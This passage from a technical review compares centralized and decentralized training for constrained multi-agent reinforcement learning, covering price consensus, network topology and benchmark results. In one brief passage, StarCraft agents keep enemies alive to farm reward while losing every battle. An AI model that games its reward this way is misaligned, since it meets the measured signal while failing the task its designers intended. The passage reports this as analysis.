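| 0.988 | 1 | 95 | 201% |
| 0.988 | 5 | 18 | 39% |

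Assuming a value of 0.9 favours the method. The published runs used ε = 0.01 and one consensus step, and an ε that small keeps ρ at 0.988 or above even if all seven buildings are directly linked. The bound then allows a violation twice as large as the limit. A larger ε would fix most of this without extra messages. In a fully connected network of seven, ε = 0.1 lowers ρ to 0.88.

### When the agents agree on the wrong price

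The corollary also assumes that the average price λ̄ reaches λ*, the price that a central coordinator would find. Without that assumption, the bound becomes

average total ≤ c + L_V × (√N·δ + N·|λ̄ − λ*|) + N·ε_approx.

In the published runs, the agents settled on an average price of 1.49, while a central coordinator settled on 2.11. The difference of 0.62 adds 8.44 × 7 × 0.62, or about 37 kWh, to a limit of 47.14, and more consensus steps do not reduce it. The agents still stayed within the limit, so the bound is very loose in this case, and the theory does not explain why they succeeded.

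Amaya-Corredor and colleagues point out that the runs used a fixed step size, while convergence to λ* requires steps that shrink over time. But shrinking steps may not be enough. Their analysis shows that the consensus steps lead to an average that weights each agent in proportion to its number of neighbours, whereas a central coordinator would weight all agents equally.

Suppose four buildings share a limit of 100 kilowatts, and one of them is a hub with links to the other three. The hub then has a weight of ½ and the others have ⅙ each. If the hub draws 10 kilowatts and the others draw 40 each, the weighted average is 25, which is an equal share of the limit, so the common price stops changing. The total is 130 kilowatts, so the agents exceed the limit by 30% even though they agree perfectly on the price. If the hub drew more than the others, the total would settle below the limit and waste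 capacity. The problem does not arise if the averaging weights give every agent the same overall influence, or if all agents have the same number of neighbours.

### Why a price is sometimes enough

In the problem Amaya-Corredor and colleagues consider, agreement on one number, the price λ, can replace a coordinator only because the dynamics are separable (no agent's actions affect another agent's state) and rewards and costs are sums over the agents. Once the price is fixed, the team's problem splits into N separate ones. Each agent maximizes its own reward minus λ times its own consumption, and needs no information about the others beyond λ.

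The duality gap also disappears, because each agent can mix its own policies as a single agent would, and correlation between agents does not affect the team's average totals.

In traffic, the best route for one car depends on where the others are driving, and a common price does not contain that information. The robots in the corridor fail the test even if neither can affect the other's movement, because the cost of a collision is not a sum of separate costs for each robot. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues exclude cooperative navigation in a shared space for similar reasons. They suggest small joint critics for clusters of strongly coupled agents as a possible extension.

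Even with separable dynamics, a common price suits average constraints much better than per-step ones. Suppose two identical 60-kilowatt chargers both run when the price is below 2 and wait when it is above 2. If their average total load is limited to 60 kilowatts, the price hovers around 2 and each charger runs about half the time, which meets the limit. But both respond to the same price, so they run at the same time and the total load alternates between 0 and 120 kilowatts. This would violate a per-step limit of 100 kilowatts about half the time. Better communication makes the problem worse because it synchronizes the chargers, which need to take turns to stay under the per-step limit.

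The bound is also hard to apply to these chargers. Under the ideal policy, their consumption jumps from 60 to 0 when the price crosses 2, so the policy has no finite L_V. A trained neural network smooths the jump, but if it closely imitates the ideal policy, its L_V is very large.

### Does the shape of the network matter?

In the consensus bound, a poorly connected network has a ρ close to 1 and a large possible violation. *DePAint* (Hassan, Wadith and colleagues, 2023) concludes that convergence does not depend on the shape of the network, which seems to contradict this. In its method, a form of networked decentralized training, each agent keeps a copy of the whole team's policy parameters, improves it using its own private reward and constraint, and averages the result with its neighbours' copies. Each agent also tracks the network's average gradient and smooths its estimates over successive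 rounds to reduce noise.

The convergence theorem gives the number of samples needed to reach an ε-stationary point as order 1/(Nε³). For a maximization problem, this is a point where the gradient's expected length is at most ε. Hassan and colleagues infer that the network's shape is irrelevant because the formula has no term for the network.

The formula comes from *MDPGT* (Jiang, Lee and colleagues, 2021), where the error does depend on the network through its spectral gap, which is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of averaging weights. The gap is small when information spreads slowly. It drops out of the leading term only late in training, once the required error is small enough, and how long that takes depends on the network.

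That phase can be long. In a ring where every agent gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, five agents nearly halve their disagreement in one round, while a hundred agents need more than 500 rounds to halve it. Hassan and colleagues found similar learning curves on ring, dense and bipartite networks, but they tested only two to five agents. Networks that small barely differ in shape, and a ring of three is already fully connected.

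The two results therefore apply under different conditions. On any connected network, disagreement fades if the agents have unlimited time and shrink their step sizes as they go. With a fixed step size, the agents create new disagreement at every step, and how much of it remains depends on the network.

A more serious problem with DePAint's theorem is that Hassan and colleagues do not show that Jiang and colleagues' proof carries over to DePAint. That proof covers maximizing reward without constraints, whereas DePAint maximizes over policies while minimizing over prices.

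The algorithm also averages the agents' prices, even though each agent has its own constraint. All agents end up with roughly the same price, which responds to the average slack across the team, so one agent's surplus can hide another's violation.

DePAint handles per-step limits by subtracting a penalty M from the constraint score whenever one is broken. M only has to exceed the largest possible slack. The penalty restricts how often the agents break these limits, but does not ensure that they never do. Suppose the largest possible slack is 10, M is 11 and the current policy has a slack of 5. If one episode in ten breaks the per-step limit in its first step, the expected penalty is 1.1, which is less than the policy's slack, so the average constraint still holds.

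### Shared constraints and coupled policies

*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* handles shared constraints without requiring separable dynamics, but every agent must observe the global state and everyone's actions. The agents average their value estimates and Lagrange multipliers with their neighbours. Their step sizes shrink at different rates, so that value estimates adapt fastest, then policies, then multipliers. Disagreement over the multipliers goes to zero with probability 1.

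The paper also argues that the constraints hold if the final prices lie strictly between zero and their cap, because a price in that range stops changing only when its constraint is exactly met. The published proof applies this reasoning to each agent's own cost, but that fails in the paper's own test, where one agent's constraint cost is always zero. Averaging the price updates over the whole network repairs the argument. If a price ends at its cap, the argument doesn't show whether the constraints hold.

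The paper's bound on lost reward is much weaker. It includes the sum of the largest possible prices, which is at least 1, although the cost the agents minimize is always between 0 and 1. The bound also has a separate term for the duality gap, which messages do not reduce.

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting an agent's action probabilities depend on the states and policy parameters of all agents within κₚ links. The agent's next state depends on its own action and its direct neighbours' current states. Influence therefore travels only a limited distance per step, and discounting has reduced the weight of a distant agent's effect by the time it arrives. If agents ignore rewards from more than κ + 2κₚ links away, the gradient error is proportional to γ^((κ+1)/κₚ),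 with the exponent rounded up.

Unlike the bound of Ying and colleagues, this one does not require weak influence, but it can shrink very slowly. With κₚ = 1, halving the error takes about 7 extra links if γ is 0.9 and about 69 if γ is 0.99. Doubling κₚ doubles these numbers, so agents that take more account of their neighbours also need information from further away.

Agents exchange Lagrange multipliers and policy parameters only with direct neighbours, but each agent maintains estimates of every agent's values, so the messages grow with the team. Dai and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true values, but not that the resulting policy is feasible. They also leave open how fast violations shrink.

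### Lost and late messages

A lost message changes the averaging weights. Suppose two agents hold prices of 0 and 2, and each moves to the midpoint when it receives the other's price. If both messages arrive, both agents hold 1. If only the message from the agent at 0 arrives, the agent at 2 moves to 1 while the agent at 0 stays there, so the average falls from 1 to ½ and both agents consume too much. Later price updates can correct for one lost message, but a link that keeps failing in one direction gives some agents permanently more influence than others, as in the hub example.

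The 2024 primal-dual method allows links to fail at random, as long as the network is connected on average and, in every round, the weights each agent gives out sum to 1 and the weights it takes in also sum to 1. For two neighbours, this means a failure must stop the messages in both directions, and both agents must detect it.

Dai and colleagues allow one-way links by using a protocol called push-sum. Each agent sends a running weight along with its numbers, and dividing by this weight corrects for unequal influence. The network can be disconnected in any single round, as long as the links used over every D rounds together connect it. But a sender must know how many receivers it has, because it divides its numbers among them, and any message lost unnoticed removes part of the total.

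The price-consensus method assumes a fixed network, and the effect of lost rounds on it can be calculated with the same recursion as before. With ρ = 0.9 and one consensus step, the bound was 10 kWh. If every message fails in a random half of the rounds, the expected bound rises to about 21 kWh. If no messages get through for 20 rounds in a row, the disagreement can grow by 0.05 per round, which adds another 22 kWh.

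None of these convergence theorems covers delayed messages. DePAint requires all agents to synchronize in every round and leaves asynchronous learning to future work. Smaller price steps reduce the error in old messages but slow the response to an overload. With a step size of α = 0.01, a building 5 kWh over its share raises its price by 0.05 per step, so a price sent ten steps ago can be off by 0.5. Reducing α to 0.001 cuts that error to 0.05, but the price then takes 200 steps instead of 20 to rise by 1.

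## Experiments on reward alone: centralized against independent training

It is hard to judge how decentralization affects constraint satisfaction without knowing how it affects reward when there is no constraint. Most experiments on reward alone compare two versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a learning algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in each update. In MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), a central critic receives the full state or all agents' observations during training. In independent PPO, each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations. Agents act on their own observations in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of decentralizing training. MAPPO is also the basis of constrained methods such as MAPPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes constraint violations.

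### StarCraft battles

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit with a limited range of sight, and the team fights units controlled by the game. The team earns reward for damaging and killing enemy units, but researchers usually report the share of battles won.

Most new methods in 2020 relied on a central estimate of the team's prospects. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that independent PPO did as well as these methods or better. On the corridor map, where six units face 24, independent PPO won 80% of test battles and MAPPO won none. The MAPPO figures came from another paper, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' own central-critic version also did substantially worse than independent PPO on several hard maps.

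A year later this advantage had disappeared. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) compiled newer results for 14 maps from two earlier papers. The table compares median win rates in percent on three hard maps.

| Map | Independent PPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | Independent PPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
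| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 |

MAPPO's win rate went from 0% to 100% on the same map, so implementation and tuning mattered far more than the type of critic. In the 2021 figures, MAPPO averaged 96% over all 14 maps and independent PPO averaged 93%. More than half of that difference comes from the largest battle, 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 94% and independent PPO won 69%.

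Other algorithms depend much more on centralized training. Zawalski and colleagues built MA-Trace, which corrects for experience collected with slightly outdated policies so that many machines can gather data at once. When they replaced its central critic with critics that each use only one agent's observations, it learned much more slowly and did not reach good performance. In their table, QMIX, a centrally trained form of Q-learning, averages 81%, while independent Q-learning averages 31%.

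Clipping may explain why independent PPO performs so well. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues switched it off, independent PPO did poorly on all six maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate instead did not have the same effect. They suggest that clipping suppresses the sudden policy changes that make teammates unpredictable. Independent Q-learning, by contrast, has trouble because it learns from stored experience in which teammates follow policies they no longer use.

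### Which tasks show a gap

The best controlled comparison is *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, by Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020). They ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks with five random starts each, and tuned every algorithm separately for each family of tasks. Independent PPO and MAPPO differ almost only in the critic, as do the independent and central versions of A2C, a simpler method without clipping. The table gives the highest average return each reached during training.

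| Task | Independent PPO | MAPPO | Independent A2C | Central A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 31.8 | 49.4 | 26.3 | 32.5 |
| Warehouse, 2 robots | 20.2 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Foraging, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Spread, 3 agents | −133.9 | −133.5 | −134.4 | −129.9 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 18.0 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 9.0 |
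| Climbing game | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |

The warehouse results are the most useful for predicting a gap between centralized and independent training. Each robot sees only the squares next to it, and each delivered shelf earns a reward of 1. MAPPO earns 5% more reward than independent PPO with two robots and 55% more with four on the same floor. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this to the narrow passages, where two robots rarely meet but four get stuck unless they coordinate. The simulator does not let robots move into an occupied square, so poor coordination reduces deliveries, but in a real warehouse it could also cause collisions.

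The gap between centralized and independent training is small when agents can see everything or can do well without much coordination. In foraging, agents collect food from a grid, and some items need several agents to lift them. Walking to the nearest food is a good strategy, especially if others do the same. The largest gap with PPO on the seven foraging tasks is 0.07, out of a maximum return of 1.

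The gap therefore tends to be large when agents have limited sight and must coordinate closely, but this is only a rough rule. On corridor, where sight is also limited, adding a central critic halved A2C's return. Rare rewards can also cancel the benefit of centralized training. Four other centrally trained methods, including QMIX, averaged at most 1.2 deliveries per episode in every warehouse, while independent PPO averaged 20 or more. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that the larger networks these methods need cannot learn from so little feedback.

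The StarCraft rows show returns, which can differ from win rates. On one map, MA-Trace's agents learned to keep their enemies alive, because the enemies' shields regenerate and every hit earns more reward. Their returns rose, but their median win rate ended at zero.

### What a central critic can and cannot do

In the version of the climbing game used in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024), two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward in the matching cell of a table. All four algorithms end up with a total reward of 175, or 7 per step, although the best pair of actions gives 11 per step. The paper explains why a central critic does not help.

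| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: second action | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: third action | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. Agent 1's first action then gives an average reward of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, its second −7.7 and its third 3.7. It learns to prefer the third action, agent 2 does too for the same reason, and they settle on a payoff of 5.

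A central critic can learn that the best cell has a payoff of 11. But agent 1 cannot control agent 2's action, so its update averages the critic's values over agent 2's actions, which gives −6.3 again. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of critic led to the payoff of 5, while a joint controller always found the payoff of 11. The loss here comes entirely from how the agents learn. The best pair of actions requires no randomness, so each agent could play its half without a coordinator once it had learned to.

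The general result rests on one equation. Let Q(h, a) be a central critic's estimate of future reward, given everyone's observation histories h and actions a. An accurate local critic for agent i has the value

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ],

which is the central value averaged over what the other agents might have seen and done. Since agent i's update takes the same average, both critics change its policy by the same amount in expectation. Nothing in the proof requires the critic to predict reward. It therefore also covers a critic that predicts the team's constraint cost, as long as each agent receives that cost.

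The central critic's updates are also at least as noisy as a local critic's. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two agents making breakfast. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If the partner picks the drink at random, a local critic's estimate for cereal is always 1.5. A central critic's estimate is 3 when the partner picks milk and 0 when the partner picks vodka. The average is the same, but an agent learning from the central critic needs more samples to find it.

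Both theorems assume that the critics are already accurate, but central critics are easier to make accurate. Cereal with milk always gives a reward of 3, so a central critic learns that value after a few tries. A local critic has to average over the partner's choices, and its estimate goes out of date whenever the partner's policy changes. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a trade-off in which a central critic reduces bias in the value estimates but increases variance in the policy updates. The balance depends on the task, which fits the mixed benchmark results. Lyu and colleagues tested a wide range of tasks and found no significant gap between central and local critics on most of them, though local critics did better where stable policies mattered.

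Critics that receive only the true state also cannot give an agent credit for gathering information. When a robot looks around a corner to check whether the way is clear, for example, the state of the warehouse does not change. Lyu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can be arbitrarily large, and recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories. MA-Trace also learned more slowly on two of the hardest StarCraft maps, and often failed there, when its critic received the full state instead of the agents' combined observations, though Zawalski and colleagues did not establish why.

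### A reported gap of 25 points

A recent result in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) seems to contradict all this. Akella tested three methods on Spread, a task where three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. MAPPO scored 1.92 and independent PPO scored −23.19. The third method, in which each agent also trains a network that adds a bonus to its own reward, scored −24.20. Akella concludes that tasks with tight coordination need centralized training.

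The three methods did not have the same settings. The main text lists the same learning rate and landmark-coverage bonus for all three, but the settings table lists a learning rate of 0.0005 for MAPPO and 0.0003 for the others. The table also lists four passes over each batch of data for MAPPO and three for the others, and no landmark bonus for the third method. These differences alone probably can't account for 25 points.

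The scores are also hard to explain for other reasons. The basic reward is minus the distances to the landmarks, minus a penalty for collisions, so it can never be positive, and MAPPO's 1.92 must include bonuses. Yet its agents covered only 0.27 landmarks on average, while those trained with independent PPO covered 0.96. Akella suggests that MAPPO's agents found positions that kept the total distance low, but the distance is lowest when agents stand on the landmarks. The independent agents may have collided constantly, but the paper gives no collision counts. The scores may also be on different scales. The statistics are inconsistent too, since the reported effect size for MAPPO against the third method is 2.84, while the published means and standard deviations imply about 42.

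Papoudakis and colleagues found almost no gap on Spread, with average returns of −133.5 for MAPPO and −133.9 for independent PPO. They trained for 20 million steps, while Akella used three random starts and at most 125,000 steps. Each agent in Spread also observes where the others are, so a central critic provides little extra information. Akella's 25-point gap is too uncertain to use as an estimate of the benefit of centralized training.

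### Messages in place of a central critic

Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, replace the central critic with messages between agents. In their method, DG-MAPPO, each agent has its own policy and critic. At each step, it sends a summary of its observation to the agents within range, which combine it with their own and pass the result on for a fixed number of hops. A learned attention mechanism weights the incoming messages. Each agent uses them to estimate the global situation, and its policy and critic both use that estimate. Neighbours also average the parameters of their message networks, and a penalty discourages them from forming different estimates. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' networked method, DG-MAPPO does not require every agent to see the global state.

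On ten StarCraft maps, DG-MAPPO won 96.5% of battles on average and MAPPO won 92.5%. The largest difference was on MMM2, where DG-MAPPO won 98.9% and MAPPO won 81.8%. MAPPO did better only in the battle with 25 agents, where it won every time and DG-MAPPO won 95.3%.

Shaik and colleagues then reduced the range from 9 units to 4 on two of the hardest maps.

| Map | Range 9 | Range 4, one hop | Range 4, as many hops as agents |
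|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 95.0% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| MMM2 | 98.9% | 90.6% | 93.1% |

Extra hops recovered about a third of the loss on the first map and less on the second. Using half as many hops as agents worked almost as well as using as many hops as agents.

These results show that a team can reach this level of performance without a central critic if its agents can communicate while they act. They do not show that messages are better than a central critic for training, because the methods also differ in the information agents have at run time. DG-MAPPO's agents keep exchanging messages during the battle, while MAPPO's agents act alone. A fairer test would let MAPPO's agents exchange the same messages. Shaik and colleagues also took the competing methods' StarCraft scores from earlier papers, and differences in implementation can have a large effect on scores on these maps. Training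 without a central critic may also require more communication, since centralized training sends less data than DG-MAPPO when every agent can reach a central server directly.

### Centralization in "independent" baselines

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that their independent PPO trains one policy network and one critic network for all agents. This parameter sharing counts as centralized training and gives each network several times as much data as any one agent would have.

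Papoudakis and colleagues repeated their experiments with a separate network for each agent. Independent PPO did about as well as before, or slightly better, on two of the five StarCraft maps. But its return fell from 18.0 to 10.3 on corridor, and from 19.4 to 4.3 on a map with three agents against five enemies. Its high scores on those two maps therefore depended on sharing a network, which is a form of centralized training. Separate networks can also hurt centrally trained agents. MA-Trace learned faster with them on some easy maps but failed completely on the hardest.

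The gap on Spread remains small when agents have separate networks. MAPPO scores −128.6 and independent PPO −132.5, a difference of 3% with overlapping confidence intervals. In the climbing game, both still earn 175. DG-MAPPO's results on StarCraft also come from agents with separate policies and critics, although these agents communicate as they act.

Amato says that methods whose agents agree in advance on a set of random seeds to use when they act could count as either centralized or decentralized training. Such seeds can serve as the shared coin that the two robots in the corridor needed.

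None of these benchmarks removes the shared team reward. In StarCraft, the game engine adds up the damage the whole team does and rewards every agent for it. A real team would need a component that measures the total and sends it to everyone, or a protocol for averaging individual rewards over a network. Shaik and colleagues describe such a protocol, but their StarCraft agents used the reward supplied by the game. Experiments with a shared limit have the same problem if they give "independent" agents the team's total cost, because they will underestimate how often agents without that total break the limit.

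## Experiments with constraints: centralized against decentralized training

Very few experiments have trained a constrained team both with and without a central component. In the closest comparison, decentralized versions of a standard method earned 5% to 19% less reward than the centralized original, and their constraint violations were 1.4 to 3.9 times as large. The other studies change several things at once, don't report violations, or don't include a decentralized version.

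### The usual centralized methods

Most of these studies use MAPPO-Lagrangian or MACPO (Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimization) as the centralized method. Shangding Gu and colleagues introduced both in 2021, and both follow the CTDE scheme.

MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a price to MAPPO. Its critics estimate one advantage for reward and one for cost, and the learner combines them as

A = A_R − λ × A_C.

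Actions with a positive A become more likely. If the constraint is shared, every agent receives the same A_C, including agents that had nothing to do with the violation.

MACPO does not carry a price over from one round to the next. Its agents update one after another, and each looks for the change Δθ in its policy parameters that solves

maximize g·Δθ subject to c + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθ·HΔθ ≤ δ.

g and b are the directions in which the estimated team reward and team cost rise fastest, and c is the current cost minus the budget. The matrix H measures how much the agent's behaviour changes, so the last condition keeps each step small. If the team's cost is 12 and its budget is 10, then c is 2 and the step must cut the estimated cost by at least 2. If no step within the size limit can do this, the agent ignores reward for that round and only reduces cost.

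The estimates include the policy changes that earlier agents have just made, so each agent must learn of those changes before it takes its turn. In theory, this sequence bounds the cost after every round, but *SafeDiSTL* explains that sampling errors and the approximations in the formula remove the guarantee for neural networks. MAPPO-Lagrangian has no such guarantee even in theory.

Studies also differ in the information these methods use at run time. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists both methods as needing the global state when the agents act, while the versions in *SafeDiSTL* use each agent's own observations.

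### One algorithm trained both ways

Ying and colleagues trained one version of MAPPO-Lagrangian with global information and two decentralized versions, and compared all three with their own method on two tasks. In Pistonball, ten pistons in a row move up and down to roll a ball from right to left, and each piston sees the ball only when it is close. A limit on each piston's accumulated height keeps it from staying high. In the wireless task, 25 users on a grid send packets to 16 access points, and a packet gets through only if no other user is sending to the same access point. Each user has a limit on how often it may send.

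In the first decentralized version, each agent observes only its neighbourhood and maximizes its own reward. In the second, it maximizes the sum of its neighbourhood's rewards. In Ying's own method, neighbours also exchange their prices and value estimates.

| Method | Pistonball reward | Pistonball violation | Wireless reward | Wireless violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, global information | 50.6 ± 2.1 | 0.069 | 3.35 ± 0.13 | 0.40 |
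| Decentralized, own reward | 41.1 ± 18.8 | 0.093 | 3.15 ± 0.61 | 1.58 |
| Decentralized, neighbourhood's reward | 48.2 ± 6.2 | 0.218 | 3.11 ± 0.67 | 1.19 |
| Ying's method | 51.8 ± 1.3 | 0.049 | 3.37 ± 0.11 | 0.19 |

In the wireless task, the decentralized versions get 6% to 7% less reward than the centralized version, well within the spread between runs, but their violations are three to four times as large. In decentralized Pistonball, adding the neighbours' rewards to each agent's own recovers three quarters of the lost reward but more than doubles the violation. When agents use only their own rewards, results vary about nine times as much between runs as in the centralized version, so some runs probably failed badly.

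The agents are coupled through the reward, however, not through these limits. A piston's height and a user's packets depend on that agent's own actions, so each agent could monitor and obey its limit alone. Missing information about the constraint therefore cannot explain the larger violations, and less stable learning is a more likely cause. The gap could well be larger with a shared power limit, where no agent can measure the total, but this experiment provides no estimate of it.

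Poor tuning is another possible cause. In a separate wireless experiment with Ying's method, a step size of 1 for the prices led to large violations, and a step size of 10 left the agents stuck in a poor policy. A larger step size worked well. Ying and colleagues searched for good settings for their own method in every experiment, but they do not say how they tuned the two decentralized versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

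With the paper's own method, a team can train without a central component and without measurable loss. Its rewards match those of centralized MAPPO-Lagrangian to within the spread. Its violations are about 30% lower in one task and 50% lower in the other, but these figures have no measure of uncertainty. Because the method is a different algorithm from MAPPO-Lagrangian, the comparison does not establish how much of the recovery comes from the messages. The decentralized MAPPO-Lagrangian that sums its neighbours' rewards already has some of the same information.

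### How far the information has to travel

Ying and colleagues also varied κ, the communication radius of their method. Most of these experiments constrain entropy, a measure of how widely an agent spreads its time over its possible states. Each agent has to meet a minimum entropy, which forces it to keep exploring.

The simplest task has ten agents in a row, each with two states. An agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbour's state. Communication radii of 1, 2 and 5 gave similar results. A radius of 0, meaning no communication, gave slightly less reward and more constraint violation during training.

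In Pistonball with ten agents, radii of 2 and 3 worked best. Without communication, the pistons could not get into position before the ball arrived, and their reward fell. Violations stayed low at every radius, as expected, since each piston can meet its limit by moving about on its own. With a radius of 2, the first three pistons learned to lift the ball all the way up. The delay reduced their reward but gave the fourth piston time for the random moves its own limit required.

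Radii of 1 and 3 performed about equally well with 20 pistons, but the larger radius needed fewer training rounds. With 10 pistons, training was slower at first with the larger radius, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the larger input each network has to process. The right radius may therefore depend as much on how fast the agents learn as on how far their influence reaches.

Communication made the clearest difference in the wireless task, where neighbours interfere with each other, and a radius of 1 was clearly better than 0. The constraint here is the opposite of the earlier one and requires each user to behave predictably. The 25 users settled into a fixed pattern in which no two of them used the same access point, but this disadvantaged some users, who stopped sending altogether. The robots in the corridor could not reach this kind of arrangement by tossing separate coins, whereas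 the wireless users reach it without randomizing.

A stricter limit sometimes raised the reward. Wireless users received more reward when they had to be more predictable, because they collided less. In Pistonball, raising the entropy minimum from 1.5 to 2.0 helped the agents escape a poor policy in which every piston stayed at the bottom, but raising it further to 2.5 forced them to make useless moves. Violating a limit therefore does not necessarily increase a decentralized method's reward.

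Ying and colleagues also replaced the adjustable penalty weight with a fixed one in a version of the wireless task where the constraint conflicts with the reward. They wanted a total violation below 1. With a fixed weight of 0.025, the agents exceeded that limit and still earned less reward than with adjustable weights. Lowering the weight to 0.024 made the reward competitive but raised the violation well above 1. It is therefore risky to compare a method with adjustable weights to a baseline with only a fixed one.

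### A comparison of reward alone

Hassan and colleagues ran their networked method, DePAint, and its centralized counterpart, CMIX, with five random starts. CMIX is a CTDE method from 2021 that extends QMIX to average and per-step constraints. In their navigation task, three to five agents each head for their own landmark and lose reward for distance and collisions. Each agent must stay inside a box at every step, and its distance from its nearest teammate must total at least 10 over the episode. DePAint's agents communicated around a ring.

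CMIX and DePAint earned similar rewards with three agents, and DePAint earned more with four and five. Hassan and colleagues conclude that the decentralized method scales better, but they compare only reward and report no constraint results for CMIX. Their plots for DePAint alone show the accumulated distance falling during the first 500 to 1,000 training steps while the reward rises. Agents in this task can evidently earn more by moving closer together, so a higher reward could reflect a better policy or poorer compliance with the constraint.

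DePAint's agents also see the global state, both in training and when they act. CMIX's agents normally act on their own observations. If Hassan and colleagues kept CMIX's design, DePAint's agents had more information when they acted, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of training without a coordinator.

The second task, predator and prey, has a more basic problem. DePAint maximizes the average reward of all agents, but when a predator catches a prey, the predator gains 1 and the prey loses 1. With one predator and one prey, these rewards cancel, so every policy earns the same total unless the simulator adds rewards that the description omits.

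In 2021, Songtao Lu and colleagues published Safe Dec-PG, an earlier networked method that was among the first to train constrained agents without a central component. Hassan and colleagues criticize its gradient estimates as noisy. Smoothing sped up DePAint's learning with five agents, but Hassan and colleagues compared DePAint only with a version without smoothing, not with Safe Dec-PG. Ying and colleagues place Safe Dec-PG among the methods that assume a visible global state or unlimited communication.

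### Coordinating pairs of agents

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces CG-CMARL and compares it with centralized and independent baselines. The method divides the team into pairs. For every pair, a shared neural network estimates the future reward and the future constraint score for each combination of the two agents' actions. The constraint score is lower the more the agents collide. When the agents act, they add the two estimates, weighting the constraint score by λ. An operator can therefore change the balance between reward and safety by changing λ, without retraining.

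An agent belongs to several pairs, and the best action may differ between them, so the agents run a procedure called Max-Sum before every step. From each of its pairs, an agent receives a score for every action it could take, which measures how good that action would be if the other member responded as well as possible. The agent then passes on to each pair the scores it received from its other pairs. After about ten rounds of messages, each agent picks the action with the highest total score.

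The journal version calls the architecture fully decentralized, but training follows the CTDE scheme. Each agent's training reward depends on how much worse the team would cover the landmarks without it, and computing this requires every agent's position. The label also overstates how decentralized the system is at run time. No single component directs the team, but every two agents form a pair that uses both members' positions and velocities, so the agents need a fully connected network to exchange information at every step.

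The test uses Spread, the landmark task from the reward-only experiments, with 3 to 10 agents and only two random starts. The table gives the share of landmarks covered at the end of an episode and the average number of colliding pairs per step. For CG-CMARL, it shows results at the value of λ that brings the number of collisions closest to MAPPO-Lagrangian's.

| Agents | Independent Q-learning | MAPPO-Lagrangian | CG-CMARL |
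|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6%, 0.052 | 10.0%, 0.007 | 47.6%, 0.006 |
| 4 | 17.2%, 0.084 | 11.2%, 0.014 | 38.5%, 0.014 |
| 6 | 15.8%, 0.106 | 7.4%, 0.031 | 33.2%, 0.030 |
| 10 | 16.7%, 0.209 | 12.6%, 0.025 | 1.9%, 0.020 |

Independent learners collide three to eight times as often as agents trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian, but the gap may not be due to decentralization alone. The independent learners also cover more landmarks, and agents that move towards the same few places have more chances to collide. In addition, their reward includes a fixed collision penalty, while MAPPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight of its penalty during training. A fair test would train independent agents with their own Lagrange multipliers, which the study does not do.

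With up to six agents, CG-CMARL covers three to five times as many landmarks as MAPPO-Lagrangian at about the same number of collisions. The weight λ that it puts on collisions has little to do with this advantage, since the three-agent result comes from λ = 0. Run-time messages don't seem to be enough either, because the Deep Coordination Graphs baseline also coordinates pairs of agents but covers only 22% to 24% of the landmarks, with at least 0.03 collisions per step. Much of the difference probably comes from the training reward, which is based on each agent's own contribution.

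The published summary says that CG-CMARL dominates all baselines, meaning that it covers at least as many landmarks at any level of safety. The detailed results contradict this for ten agents. With λ = 2, CG-CMARL covers 12.2% of the landmarks with 0.034 collisions, and MAPPO-Lagrangian does slightly better on both measures. The 12.2% average is unreliable because a standard deviation of 12.3 points over two runs implies about 21% coverage in one and 4% in the other. For three agents, the main text reports 70% to 82% coverage at moderate values of λ, but the highest figure in the results table is 47.6%.

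The constraint in this experiment allows no collisions, and no method satisfies it. At λ = 1, the chance that a given pair is colliding stays between 0.1% and 0.2% for every team size, which the study presents as evidence that safety scales well. But a shared limit applies to the total number of collisions, which rises about sixteenfold between teams of three and teams of ten, since a team of three has 3 pairs and a team of ten has 45. The larger teams also had an easier task, because the simulation shrinks the agents when there are more than four.

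### Finding the agent responsible

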